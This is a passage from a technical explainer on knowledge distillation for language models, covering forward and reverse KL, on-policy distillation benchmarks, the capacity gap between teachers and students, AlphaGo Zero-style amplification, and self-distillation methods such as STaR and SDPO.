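Forward KL is lower for student B. It weights each gap by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalizes student A for neglecting method 2, which the teacher uses about half the time. Reverse KL weights each gap by the student's own probability, so it penalizes student B for the failed mixture, which makes up a third of student B's attempts and almost none of the teacher's. Reverse KL is therefore lower for student A, which succeeds in 98% of its attempts, as often as the teacher.

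Gu and colleagues argue that this makes reverse KL better for small models. With reverse KL, a student too small to copy every solution method can learn one properly and ignore the rest, whereas forward KL pushes it to cover everything the teacher might write, even if it then produces text the teacher never would.

The student's answers become less varied as a result. Agarwal and colleagues found that switching from forward to reverse KL on news summaries reduced variety and often improved quality, especially at a high sampling temperature. The best choice depended on the task, and their main comparison used forward KL for both summaries and arithmetic, still on text written by the student. Less variety also makes voting and search less useful, because both rely on attempts that differ.

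On-policy distillation also shares a limit with reinforcement learning, since the teacher can't score a useful step that the student never writes. Developers therefore usually start with off-policy distillation here too.

### The Qwen3 comparison

The 8B experiment that Thinking Machines cite comes from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Alibaba's researchers trained the same starting model with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and coding problems.

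| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on every test and used a tenth of the GPU hours. It led by 10 points on the 2025 AIME but by only 2 on GPQA-Diamond, which relies more on knowledge.

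As in DeepSeek's comparison, the GPU hours don't include the compute used to produce the teacher. Alibaba used its 32B and 235B models as teachers for its smaller ones, and both had learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

Alibaba's researchers also measured the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left this figure unchanged at 90.0% for the 2024 AIME and 83.3% for the 2025 AIME, while distillation raised it to 93.3% and 86.7%. They conclude that a stronger teacher extends what the student can solve, while reinforcement learning only makes the student more reliable. The gain from distillation is one extra problem on each exam, which is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

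### How Thinking Machines count the saving

Thinking Machines repeated the experiment, starting from their own 8B student, which had reached 60% on the 2024 AIME through off-policy distillation. On-policy distillation raised it to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts. They estimated that reaching 70% off-policy would take 2 million prompts. The table gives the computation in units of 10¹⁸ operations.

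| Training | AIME 2024 | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 400,000 prompts, off-policy | 60% | 850 | 380 |
| Continuing off-policy to 2 million (estimate) | about 70% | 3,400 | 1,500 |
| Continuing on-policy instead | 70% | 84 | 82 |

They report savings of 9, 18 and 30 times, depending on what they count:

- **9 times:** the teacher's solutions already exist, as they did here in a public dataset, so writing them costs nothing. This compares 1,500 with 84 + 82.
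- **18 times:** the saving in GPU hours. Scoring finished text runs in parallel and takes little time, and leaving out the teacher's 84 gives about this figure.
- **30 times:** the developer has to pay for the teacher's solutions too. This compares 3,400 + 1,500 with 84 + 82.

All three figures depend on the estimate for 2 million prompts, and they leave out the first 400,000, which both routes need. If that stage is added to both, including the teacher's compute, the totals from the base model to 70% are about 6,130 without on-policy distillation and 1,400 with it, a saving of between four and five times. However, the table overstates the compute for on-policy distillation, because Thinking Machines counted a 32B teacher but used an 8B one, which worked slightly better.

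In another experiment, the teacher and student were the same size. Thinking Machines trained an 8B base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in under 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation. It came close even when it practised on a single mathematics problem, with 5,120 attempts in all. Thinking Machines suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, and that a student can learn the strategy quickly once it has been found.

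Keeping a large teacher running throughout training is also inconvenient. In *Lightning OPD* (2026), the student writes its solutions once, the teacher scores them once, and training reuses the stored scores. This works well only if the model that scores the solutions is the one that taught the student in the off-policy stage. The researchers used one eight-GPU machine to train a 30B mixture-of-experts model that scored 71.0% on the 2024 AIME.

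### When the teacher's scores don't help

A teacher with higher benchmark scores can fail to improve a student. Li and colleagues find that a teacher helps only if it reasons in a similar way to the student and has abilities that the student's earlier training didn't cover. All their experiments were in mathematics.

To test the first condition, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each of two 4B teachers that had broadly similar scores. One was Alibaba's finished Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode turned off. They made the other by applying reinforcement learning directly to the 4B base model. The student learned more from this second teacher. They explain this by token overlap, the share of the student's most probable next tokens that are also among the teacher's most probable. The second teacher had a higher overlap with the student at the start. The overlaps became similar later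 in training, but the difference in accuracy remained.

For the second condition, they used the 1.5B and 7B models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions. The 1.5B model improved little with the 7B model as its teacher, but much more with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, the same 7B model after further reinforcement learning. A pair of Qwen teachers showed the same pattern. DeepSeek's two models had learned from the same solutions, so the larger one could teach the smaller one little that was new, even though it scored higher.

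Li and colleagues also ran distillation backwards, using a weaker model to teach a stronger one. The student was JustRL-1.5B, which is DeepSeek's 1.5B model after further reinforcement learning, and the teacher was the same model before that training. The student lost almost exactly what reinforcement learning had added. When they replaced the teacher with DeepSeek's 7B model, which scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, the student fell to about the same level. A perfect copy of the 7B model would have kept the higher score, so the student seems to have learned only the patterns that the 7B and 1.5B teachers share. Developers can't choose a teacher by its benchmark scores alone, because a poor choice can destroy abilities the student already has.

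Token overlap separates the runs that worked from those that didn't. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, DeepSeek's 1.5B model closed more than 80% of the gap between them, and the overlap rose from about 72% to 91%. With the 7B teacher, accuracy didn't improve and the overlap hardly changed. The shared tokens carried 97 to 99% of both models' probability, and training on those tokens alone worked almost as well as training on all the student's likely tokens. On-policy distillation thus mostly adjusts the probabilities of tokens that were already likely under the student model. Rising overlap is a useful sign that training is working, but it doesn't explain the failures, because the training is designed to increase agreement with the teacher.

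Given one correct and one incorrect solution by the student, the failed 7B teacher still gave the correct one a higher average score 75% of the time, compared with 73% for JustRL-1.5B. Li and colleagues suspect that the 7B teacher's corrections to individual tokens pull the student's parameters in different directions and partly cancel out, but they haven't tested this.

Long solutions cause another problem. Li and colleagues took student solutions of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and let the teacher continue. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Some of this decline is expected, because the teacher has less of the solution left to change. But students also did best when Li and colleagues limited solutions to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000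 and 15,000, training became unstable in its later stages, and in the 15,000-token run the instability began at the ends of the solutions and spread towards the beginning. This is a problem for reasoning models, whose chains of thought are often longer than that.

Li and colleagues found two remedies for some failures. They returned to the finished Qwen3-4B, the less successful teacher of the 1.7B model, and first trained the student on 200,000 of the teacher's written solutions. On-policy distillation then started from a higher overlap, ran more smoothly and produced a better student. Using problems from the teacher's own training also helped, though it made the student's output less varied. Neither remedy gives the teacher new abilities, so they help only when the first condition is the obstacle.

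### Smaller models and merged specialists

Developers use on-policy distillation both to make smaller models and to combine several models of the same size into one. Only the first use is evidence that a small model can match a large one.

Alibaba compressed its larger Qwen3 models by using off-policy and then on-policy distillation to train five dense models, from 0.6B to 14B parameters, and a 30B mixture-of-experts model. On the 2024 AIME, the finished 8B model scored 76.0 and the 4B model 73.8, while the two models that may have taught them scored 81.4 and 85.7. The 1.7B model scored 48.3 and the 0.6B model only 10.7. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two stages for small models that also accept images.

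Developers of several large models in 2026 use this method to merge specialist models into one. Reinforcement learning in one area can damage a model's abilities in another, so developers make several copies of a model and train each in a single area, such as mathematics or software engineering. They then train one student of the same size on problems from every area, and the specialist in each problem's area scores the student's attempts.

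*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives results for a model with 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active, from the Chinese company Xiaomi. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and BrowseComp tests whether it can do difficult web searches.

| Test | Before merging | Best teacher | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
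| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The merged model nearly matches or slightly beats its teachers in mathematics and coding, but achieves only a third of the available gain in web search. In creative writing, the best teacher was the unmerged model, and the merged model got worse. Xiaomi's default method also rewards correct final answers, which may explain how the merged model beats some of its teachers.

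In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues at Xiaomi (2026) later ran a controlled comparison of ways to merge specialist models into one. They trained specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering from the same 30B model, and scored each method on a scale where 0 is the model before merging and 1 is the level of the specialists. On-policy distillation scored 0.94, reinforcement learning on all three areas together 0.88, fine-tuning on the specialists' written solutions 0.82, and averaging the specialists' parameters 0.33.

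Because the teachers were the same, the comparison with fine-tuning isolates the benefit of using the student's own text. The benefit was largest in software engineering, where on-policy distillation closed 95% of the gap to the specialist and fine-tuning closed 65%. Li and colleagues had doubted that the method would extend to tasks like these, which involve many successive actions. It may have worked partly because the specialists and the student all came from the same starting model. Ma and colleagues found this shared origin critical for stable training, and it fits the condition that teacher and student should reason alike.

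DeepSeek replaced its entire final stage of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. It trained separate specialists for different subjects and levels of reasoning effort, then merged more than ten of them into each V4 model by reducing a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists into a 250B model. Each problem goes to only one teacher, so adding specialists doesn't increase the computation spent on scoring. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists more examples, including Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2.

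*Micius-Flash* (November 2026) reports merging four specialists with forward KL instead of reverse KL, computed on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens plus one category for all the others. The argument that a small student must leave something out is weaker when the student is as large as its teachers.

*GLM-5* (2026) describes a related use, repairing damage from earlier training. GLM-5 went through several stages of reinforcement learning, each of which could weaken skills from the stages before. In a final stage, its developers restored those skills by using earlier versions of the model as teachers. Thinking Machines measured this kind of repair on a smaller scale, with Qwen3-8B. Training the model on a mixture of internal company documents and chat data raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation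 from the original Qwen3-8B then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the company score to 41%.

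## When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

In some of the failed on-policy runs, the teacher scored higher than the student but reasoned too differently to help it. A good teacher can also be a poor choice when the student learns from the teacher's written solutions or full probabilities. Researchers call it a capacity gap when the same student, trained by the same method, turns out worse with a more capable teacher than with a less capable one.

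There are two possible explanations. The student may be too small, as the name suggests, with too few parameters or layers to represent the answer, in which case no teacher could help. Or suitable parameter values may exist that training on this data doesn't find, in which case a different teacher, other data or longer training might succeed. Only the first explanation would imply a minimum size for a reasoning model.

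Early researchers mostly tried to make the teacher easier to follow. Cho and Hariharan (2019) stopped the teacher's training early. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2020) placed models of intermediate size between teacher and student, so that each learned from the next larger one. Stanton and colleagues (2021) found that even students large enough to reproduce their teachers' probabilities often failed to do so, which suggests that the problem lies in training as well as size.

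### A formula for the student's loss

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities. The researchers tested each model on new text and measured its cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better.

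For ordinary training on the text itself, they fitted this formula to 73 runs:

L_ordinary = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that remains however large the model and its training set become. For distillation, they fitted a longer formula to 697 runs:

L_student = L_teacher + L_teacher^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_teacher / (d₁ × L_ordinary))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A′ / N^α′ + B′ / D^β′)^γ′

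Here L_ordinary is the loss the same student would reach with ordinary training on the same number of tokens. Everything added to L_teacher is the student's shortfall relative to its teacher. The last factor shrinks as the student gets more parameters or tokens. The other two depend on the teacher and make the shortfall grow as the teacher improves.

The expression in square brackets makes this a broken power law. In a plain power law, doubling one quantity multiplies the other by the same factor everywhere on the curve, while in a broken one that factor changes. Here the change depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the student could reach on its own.

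For a student with 1 billion parameters and 250 billion training tokens, the published constants give these results:

| Teacher's loss | Student's shortfall | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.03 | 2.23 |
| 2.0 | 0.17 | 2.17 |
| 1.8 | 0.39 | 2.19 |

Improving the teacher from 2.2 to 2.0 helps the student. Improving it by another 0.20 adds 0.22 to the shortfall, so the student gets worse by 0.02 and ends up at 2.19, the same as with ordinary training. That rise is about the size of the formula's 1% error, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove that this student would suffer. The actual runs do show the gap. As the teachers improved, some students stopped improving and then got worse, and the KL divergence between teacher and student rose in every case.

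The teacher's size doesn't appear in the formula, so a large teacher trained briefly and a smaller one trained for longer produce about the same student if they have the same loss. Busbridge and colleagues tested this on small networks trained on an artificial puzzle. When they gave a teacher of fixed size more training data, its student still got worse beyond a certain point. They conclude that the gap depends on how well the teacher and student have each learned the task, and that a difference in size is one special case.

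### How a better teacher can do harm

The same paper proves that the gap occurs in a simple mathematical model where the target is a sum of many basic functions. The teacher can use only the first m of these functions and the student only the first n, and each has a limit on the sum of its squared weights.

Suppose the target has 16 functions, each with weight 1, and the squared weights in each model, teacher or student, can sum to at most 4. A teacher that can use only four of the functions gives each a weight of 1 and misses the other 12, for a squared error of 12. A student that can use the same four copies it exactly and has the same error. A stronger teacher that can use all 16 gives each a weight of 0.5 to stay within the limit, which lowers its squared error to 16 × 0.25 = 4. But the student can still copy only the first four functions, now at half weight, so its error rises to 4 ×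 0.25 + 12 = 13.

The better teacher uses part of its limited budget for functions the student can't use. If the student had trained directly on the target, it would have given its four functions full weight and had an error of 12. So although this student is too small to represent the whole target, it can represent a better answer than the one it learned from the better teacher. Real networks have no such explicit budget, and the model shows only that this mechanism is possible.

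### When distillation beats ordinary training

If a good teacher already exists and the student's training is limited, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training. Ordinary training catches up once the student has enough tokens or computation, and larger students need more of them to reach that point. If the developer also has to train the teacher and will use it for only one student, ordinary training is the better use of the same total computation. Distillation can still be worthwhile when one teacher serves many students or is itself a useful product.

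How good the teacher must be depends on the student. In runs with about 20 training tokens per parameter, every teacher that Busbridge and colleagues tried gave a 198M-parameter student a lower loss than ordinary training did. A 1.82B-parameter student benefited only from teachers trained with the largest budget, 10²¹ operations.

With unlimited data, the formula for ordinary training gives a 1B model a loss of about 2.08, lower than that of any of the three distilled students in the table. Distillation, also with unlimited data, reaches the same loss only with the best possible choice of teacher. With any other teacher, the student's loss stays higher. The student's size determines this minimum loss, and the teacher also affects how quickly the student approaches it.

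These results come from predicting web text. Most of the models scored close to chance on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and the students never trained on sampled solutions. The broad pattern may carry over to reasoning models, but a developer can't use the fitted constants to choose a reasoning teacher.

### Small students and long solutions

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reported a capacity gap in training on written reasoning. The study compared a small teacher, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with a large one, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. It also compared short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with long ones from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. All the problems came from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and the study used only those that both teachers in a comparison had solved. This left 4,539 solutions per teacher in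 the comparison of sizes and 5,383 in the comparison of lengths.

Students with 3 billion parameters or fewer didn't consistently benefit from the large teacher or the long solutions, and often did better with the small teacher or the short solutions. The proposed remedy was to mix both kinds of solutions in a ratio of four to one. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, mixing long and short solutions raised scores on MATH and on AMC, a mathematics contest, by more than 8 points compared with training on long solutions alone. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers raised scores on MATH, AMC and AIME by more than 7 points compared with using the large teacher's solutions alone.

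The AMC set has only 40 questions, so 8 points is about three questions, and 7 points on AIME is about two. The MATH test has 5,000 questions, so an 8-point gain there is far too large to be chance. But the 3B student was the same model as the small teacher, so it was learning from solutions it could already write. These would probably change it less than solutions from a much larger model.

### The 2026 re-examination

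In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated these experiments with the original data and training settings. They also reported the student's score before distillation, which the 2025 study had left out. Distillation had lowered the student's score in most cases, so the 2025 comparison had mostly ranked teachers by how much they lowered it.

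The students were recent instruction-tuned models that had already learned a good deal of mathematics. Training on a few thousand more solutions may have made them forget some of it, or replaced good habits with a less suitable style. Kajitsuka and colleagues do not determine the cause, though they found less damage in runs with fewer parameter updates.

This also casts doubt on mixing as a remedy. The 2025 study used batches ten times as large for mixed solutions as for unmixed ones. Both kinds of run went through their data twice, so the mixed runs made a tenth as many parameter updates. When Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase trained a 7B student with the larger batches throughout, it scored at least as well on 500 MATH problems with the large teacher's solutions alone as with the mixture. They didn't repeat this test with a 3B student or with the mixture of long and short solutions, so mixing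 may still help in those cases. But the original scores don't show how much of the effect came from the data and how much from the batch size.

For a fairer test, they used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles such as sorting words, tracking swapped objects and closing sequences of brackets. They chose 15 tasks on which the teachers had scored at least 30 points higher than the students on average. The students had 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters, always fewer than their teachers. Each teacher supplied all its correct solutions, including those to problems the other teacher got wrong.

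The table gives average accuracy over all tasks and student sizes, along with the results when each teacher's data covered only the problems both had solved.

| Teachers compared | Training problems | Smaller or short-solution teacher | Larger or long-solution teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B and 72B | All that each teacher solved | 67.5 | 68.0 |
| 14B and 72B | Only those both solved | 65.7 | 64.3 |
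| Short and long solutions | All that each teacher solved | 67.8 | 69.1 |
| Short and long solutions | Only those both solved | 64.9 | 66.1 |

When trained on the same problems, the 72B teacher's students scored slightly lower than the 14B teacher's. Most of the difference came from the smallest student, the 0.5B model, which averaged 44.0 with the 14B teacher and 39.7 with the 72B teacher. The 1.5B model did slightly better with the 72B teacher. When students trained on all of their teacher's correct solutions, the larger teacher's extra data made up for the difference. This was clearest on the bracket puzzles, where the two teachers' students differed by an average of 18.5 points with all the data and 0.25 points with the same problems.

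Long solutions did no harm on average, even to the 0.5B student, which scored 46.5 with the long-solution teacher and 44.6 with the short-solution one on the same problems. This shows that small students don't always need to avoid long solutions, but it doesn't overturn the 2025 finding for contest mathematics, because these puzzles probably need shorter reasoning.

If there is a capacity gap, the weaker teacher should be better for the smallest students and lose its advantage as students grow. The researchers also looked for this pattern. Among tasks where distillation helped, they found it in 8 of 11 when they compared teacher sizes and in 2 of 10 when they compared solution lengths. With teachers from Google's Gemma family, they found it in 1 of 5. Most of these results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task. When the researchers repeated four tasks with three random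 seeds each, the pattern was not consistent across seeds for any task.

This criticism doesn't apply to the results of Busbridge and colleagues, because they compared every distilled student with ordinary training. For written reasoning, the gap is probably real for some very small students on some tasks, but the claim that models of 3B or less generally learn badly from strong reasoners is no longer well supported. The evidence for it came from training on about 5,000 solutions per teacher, whereas DeepSeek trained R1's students on more than 800,000. Developers should check that distillation improves the student before they compare teachers. If the teachers differ greatly in accuracy, the stronger one is usually the better choice, partly because it supplies more correct solutions.

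### What the gap implies about a minimum size

If a student scores 44 with one teacher and 40 with a stronger one, its network has enough parameters and layers to score 44. The 4-point drop therefore comes from the choice of data, the style of the stronger teacher's solutions or the training settings.

Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *TeacherGRPO* by adapting the teacher to the student. They first trained a 3B teacher to imitate the probabilities of its 0.5B student. On questions about dates, this raised the student's accuracy after distillation from 30.2% to 38.5%. But when they trained the teacher this way for twice as long, its own accuracy fell from 59.2% to 43.8%, and its student reached only 29.0%.

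Their final method trains the teacher with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers, for agreeing with the student's probabilities and for leaving out unnecessary steps. The reward for agreement focuses at first on the tokens where teacher and student differ most. Across four reasoning tests, the 0.5B student averaged 33.1 before distillation, 39.2 after learning from the original teacher and 45.5 after learning from the adapted one. The teacher's average also rose, from 67.9 to 69.4, which may explain part of the gain. But on the science questions, the teacher's score fell from 81.7 to 81.2 while the student's rose from 40.7 to 45.2.

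The student's size didn't change, so the extra points came from better teaching. It still finished 24 points behind its teacher, and the experiment can't show how much of that gap more training could close. The task may require a minimum model size, but a student's failure to learn from one teacher is weak evidence for that, particularly since VibeThinker-3B matches much larger models on contest mathematics. Stronger evidence would be a proof that no network of a given size can do the task, or failures that persist across many teachers, datasets and training methods.

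## Training a model on its own more expensive answers

A student needs a teacher that is better at something, so developers need another way to improve their best model. They can use the model itself as the teacher, because most models answer better when they spend more computation on each question, which is called amplification. The model might choose the most common of many answers, search through possible next steps, discard attempts that fail an automatic check, or try again after seeing its errors.

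Let M be the model and Amp(M) the procedure that gives M many attempts or extra help. The developer trains a new model to produce Amp(M)'s answers in one attempt. The new model then replaces M in the procedure, which should produce even better answers because it starts from a better model. For a reasoning model, one attempt normally still includes a chain of thought, and training it to answer without one is a separate problem.

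The loop improves the model only if Amp(M) is better than M. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts. With eight attempts and a reliable checker, it will find a correct solution 94% of the time. Voting also works if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. But if one wrong answer appears in 40% of attempts, voting will select it, and training on the result will teach the new model that mistake. The loop therefore needs a way to filter out errors. The new model must also be able to learn the improvement with less computation than Amp(M) and perhaps less information.

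### AlphaGo Zero

The loop has worked best in the board game Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). Its network takes a position and returns a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. The amplifier is Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the network to explore continuations.

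Each search consists of 1,600 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of simulations that have included it. The search therefore starts with moves the network rates as probable and turns to others if those lead to bad positions. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the software updates Q for every move on the way there. After 1,600 simulations, the share that went through each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favours much stronger moves than p does.

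The program plays whole games against itself this way, and training then reduces

loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, +1 or −1, the sum runs over the moves a, and the last term keeps the parameters θ small. The middle term is the usual distillation loss, with the search as the teacher. The first term trains the network's evaluations to match actual results. Since the rules of Go decide who won, a persistent misjudgement eventually shows up as lost games.

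AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict expert human moves. That network predicted the moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

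How much a network learns from the search depends on its design. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of self-play games and combined each with the same search. A newer type of layer raised playing strength by more than 600 Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Using one network for both moves and evaluations instead of two separate networks added about 600 more.

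They then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. It had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without search, when it played its most probable move. If the rating scale holds over a gap that large, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

This gap is the most direct measure available of what the network failed to learn in training, but it is somewhat too large. Part of it comes from search that the network never saw, because the full program had five seconds per move in this tournament, while the 1,600-simulation searches used in training take about 0.4 seconds. The network still learned a great deal. Its rating of 3,055 is just below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 by using search on 176 GPUs.

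### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) studied the imitation step by itself, using a single round of distillation. They took positions from 10 million online chess games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, search for 50 milliseconds on each legal move. This gave 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would take one copy of Stockfish about 24 years to produce. They then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates.

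The largest network has 16 layers and predicts how good a given move is in a given position. To choose a move, it scores every legal one, which takes about 30 forward passes in a typical position. In fast games on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Stockfish, with the same 50 milliseconds per legal move, reached 2,713 against programs. On chess puzzles that require a whole sequence of correct moves, the network solved 95.4% and Stockfish 99.8%. Memorization can't explain the network's score, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

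The network's only input is the current position, so it can't tell when it is about to repeat a position for the third time, which makes the game a draw. In a winning position, many moves score close to 100%, and it may switch between plans without finishing the game. It also makes occasional tactical mistakes. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule against repetition and let Stockfish choose the move when the network's top five moves all looked certain to win. The 2,895 rating therefore reflects a small amount of search.

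The table compares networks with and without search. AlphaZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program trained the same way. Ratings in Go and chess are on different scales, and the programs used different amounts of search, so the rating gaps can be compared only roughly.

| Program | Network alone | With search | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
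| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |
| 270M network, against its teacher Stockfish (chess) | 2,299 | 2,711 | 412 |

A larger network narrows the gap, but with diminishing returns. Networks with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters had ratings of 2,025, 2,259 and 2,299. In a separate test with small networks of equal size, accuracy on puzzles rose from 54.7% with two layers to 81.3% with 16, then fell to 79.5% with 32. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether closing the rest of the gap would take a larger network or a different design. Design clearly matters. They acknowledge that the Leela team's networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) play better than their own at a similar size and with less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a 15-layer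 Leela network that plays at grandmaster level with a single forward pass per move.

### From expert iteration to self-distillation

In 2017, Anthony, Tian and Barber named the general method expert iteration and tested it on the board game Hex. Zelikman and colleagues applied a similar method to language models in 2022 with STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. The model writes out its reasoning for each problem, and the software keeps the solutions that reach the right answer. For each problem it got wrong, the model gets the answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads to it. The model then trains on all the successful reasoning, without the hints, and the process repeats. On a test of commonsense questions, a 6B model trained this way did about as well as a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

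Tree search has been harder to transfer to language models. DeepSeek's researchers tried it while developing R1 but gave it up, because a partial text has far more possible continuations than a Go position and they couldn't train a reliable model to judge half-finished solutions. Most developers use a simpler form of amplification, sampling several answers and checking them. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used to train R1, samples a group of answers to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average.

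A pass or fail mark carries little information, and if every answer in the group fails, GRPO gets no training signal from the problem. Self-distillation methods try to get more signal from each attempt by giving the model extra information and using the informed model as its own teacher. VibeThinker-3B's training also included a self-distillation stage.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced a method called SDPO. The model answers a question and receives feedback, such as an error message or one of its own successful answers. A copy of the model that sees the feedback then scores each token of the attempt, as the teacher does in on-policy distillation. In one example, the model wrote a function that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was not to include n. The copy gave low scores to the few tokens that set the end of the range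 and left the scores of the rest almost unchanged.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO with Qwen3-8B on 131 problems from LiveCodeBench. The model solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. Training used the same 131 problems, with half of each one's tests, so these figures measure progress on the practice problems. After five hours of training, SDPO beat GRPO on held-out chemistry questions, 80.9% to 74.5%, but trailed it on held-out biology questions, 56.8% to 59.9%.

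The student also outperformed its first teacher, which was the same model before training, but with access to feedback. That teacher solved 42.5% of the coding problems, while the student solved 48.3% without feedback after 60 steps of training. Letting the teacher improve along with the student added little, however. The best score was 48.8% with the teacher frozen at its starting parameters and 50.6% with a teacher that improved slowly. When the teacher changed as fast as the student, training eventually broke down, and the best score was 36.1%.

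SDPO works poorly when the model rarely succeeds, because an error message shows that something failed without explaining how to fix it. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the model write an explanation of each failure and keep a list of lessons for later problems, both of which the teacher sees. They tested this on Manufactoria, where the model writes programs in an unfamiliar language to recognise patterns on a tape. On problems held back from training, Qwen3-4B solved 0.4% at the start, 1.0% after SDPO and 35.8% with the new method. The gains were much smaller on other tasks, such as simulations of bouncing objects, where the same model went from 0% to 4.3%.

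Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) simplified the idea further in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*. Their model attempts a software task, writes an account of what went right or wrong, and trains only on that account, not directly on its actions. Within 1.3 hours, this raised a 4B model from 44.2% to 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while GRPO took 8.3 hours to reach 48.0%. The one-point difference is only five of the 500 tasks, so the time saving is the more reliable result.

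The last row of the next table comes from *Learning from Evolving Errors* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). The model wrote itself a hint about its first mistake, retried, and wrote a new hint if it failed again. The training rewards the changes that the hints suggest. The model wrote the hints using reference solutions from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so this isn't a closed loop.

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation or self-explanation |
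|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench | 27.9 | 41.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Manufactoria | 0.4 | no figure given | 35.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, SWE-bench Verified | 44.2 | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, average of three mathematics contests | 61.2 | 62.3 | 65.8 |

The smallest models gain less from SDPO. Hübotter and colleagues found that it only slightly outperformed GRPO on the smaller Qwen3 models and did worse on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A model has to interpret the feedback correctly to be a useful teacher, and weak models often can't. Feedback doesn't always help larger models either. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), a model learning to write fast GPU code scored 26.3% when its teacher was given the results of running the code and 30.4% when the teacher wasn't.

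### When the better answer is the wrong lesson

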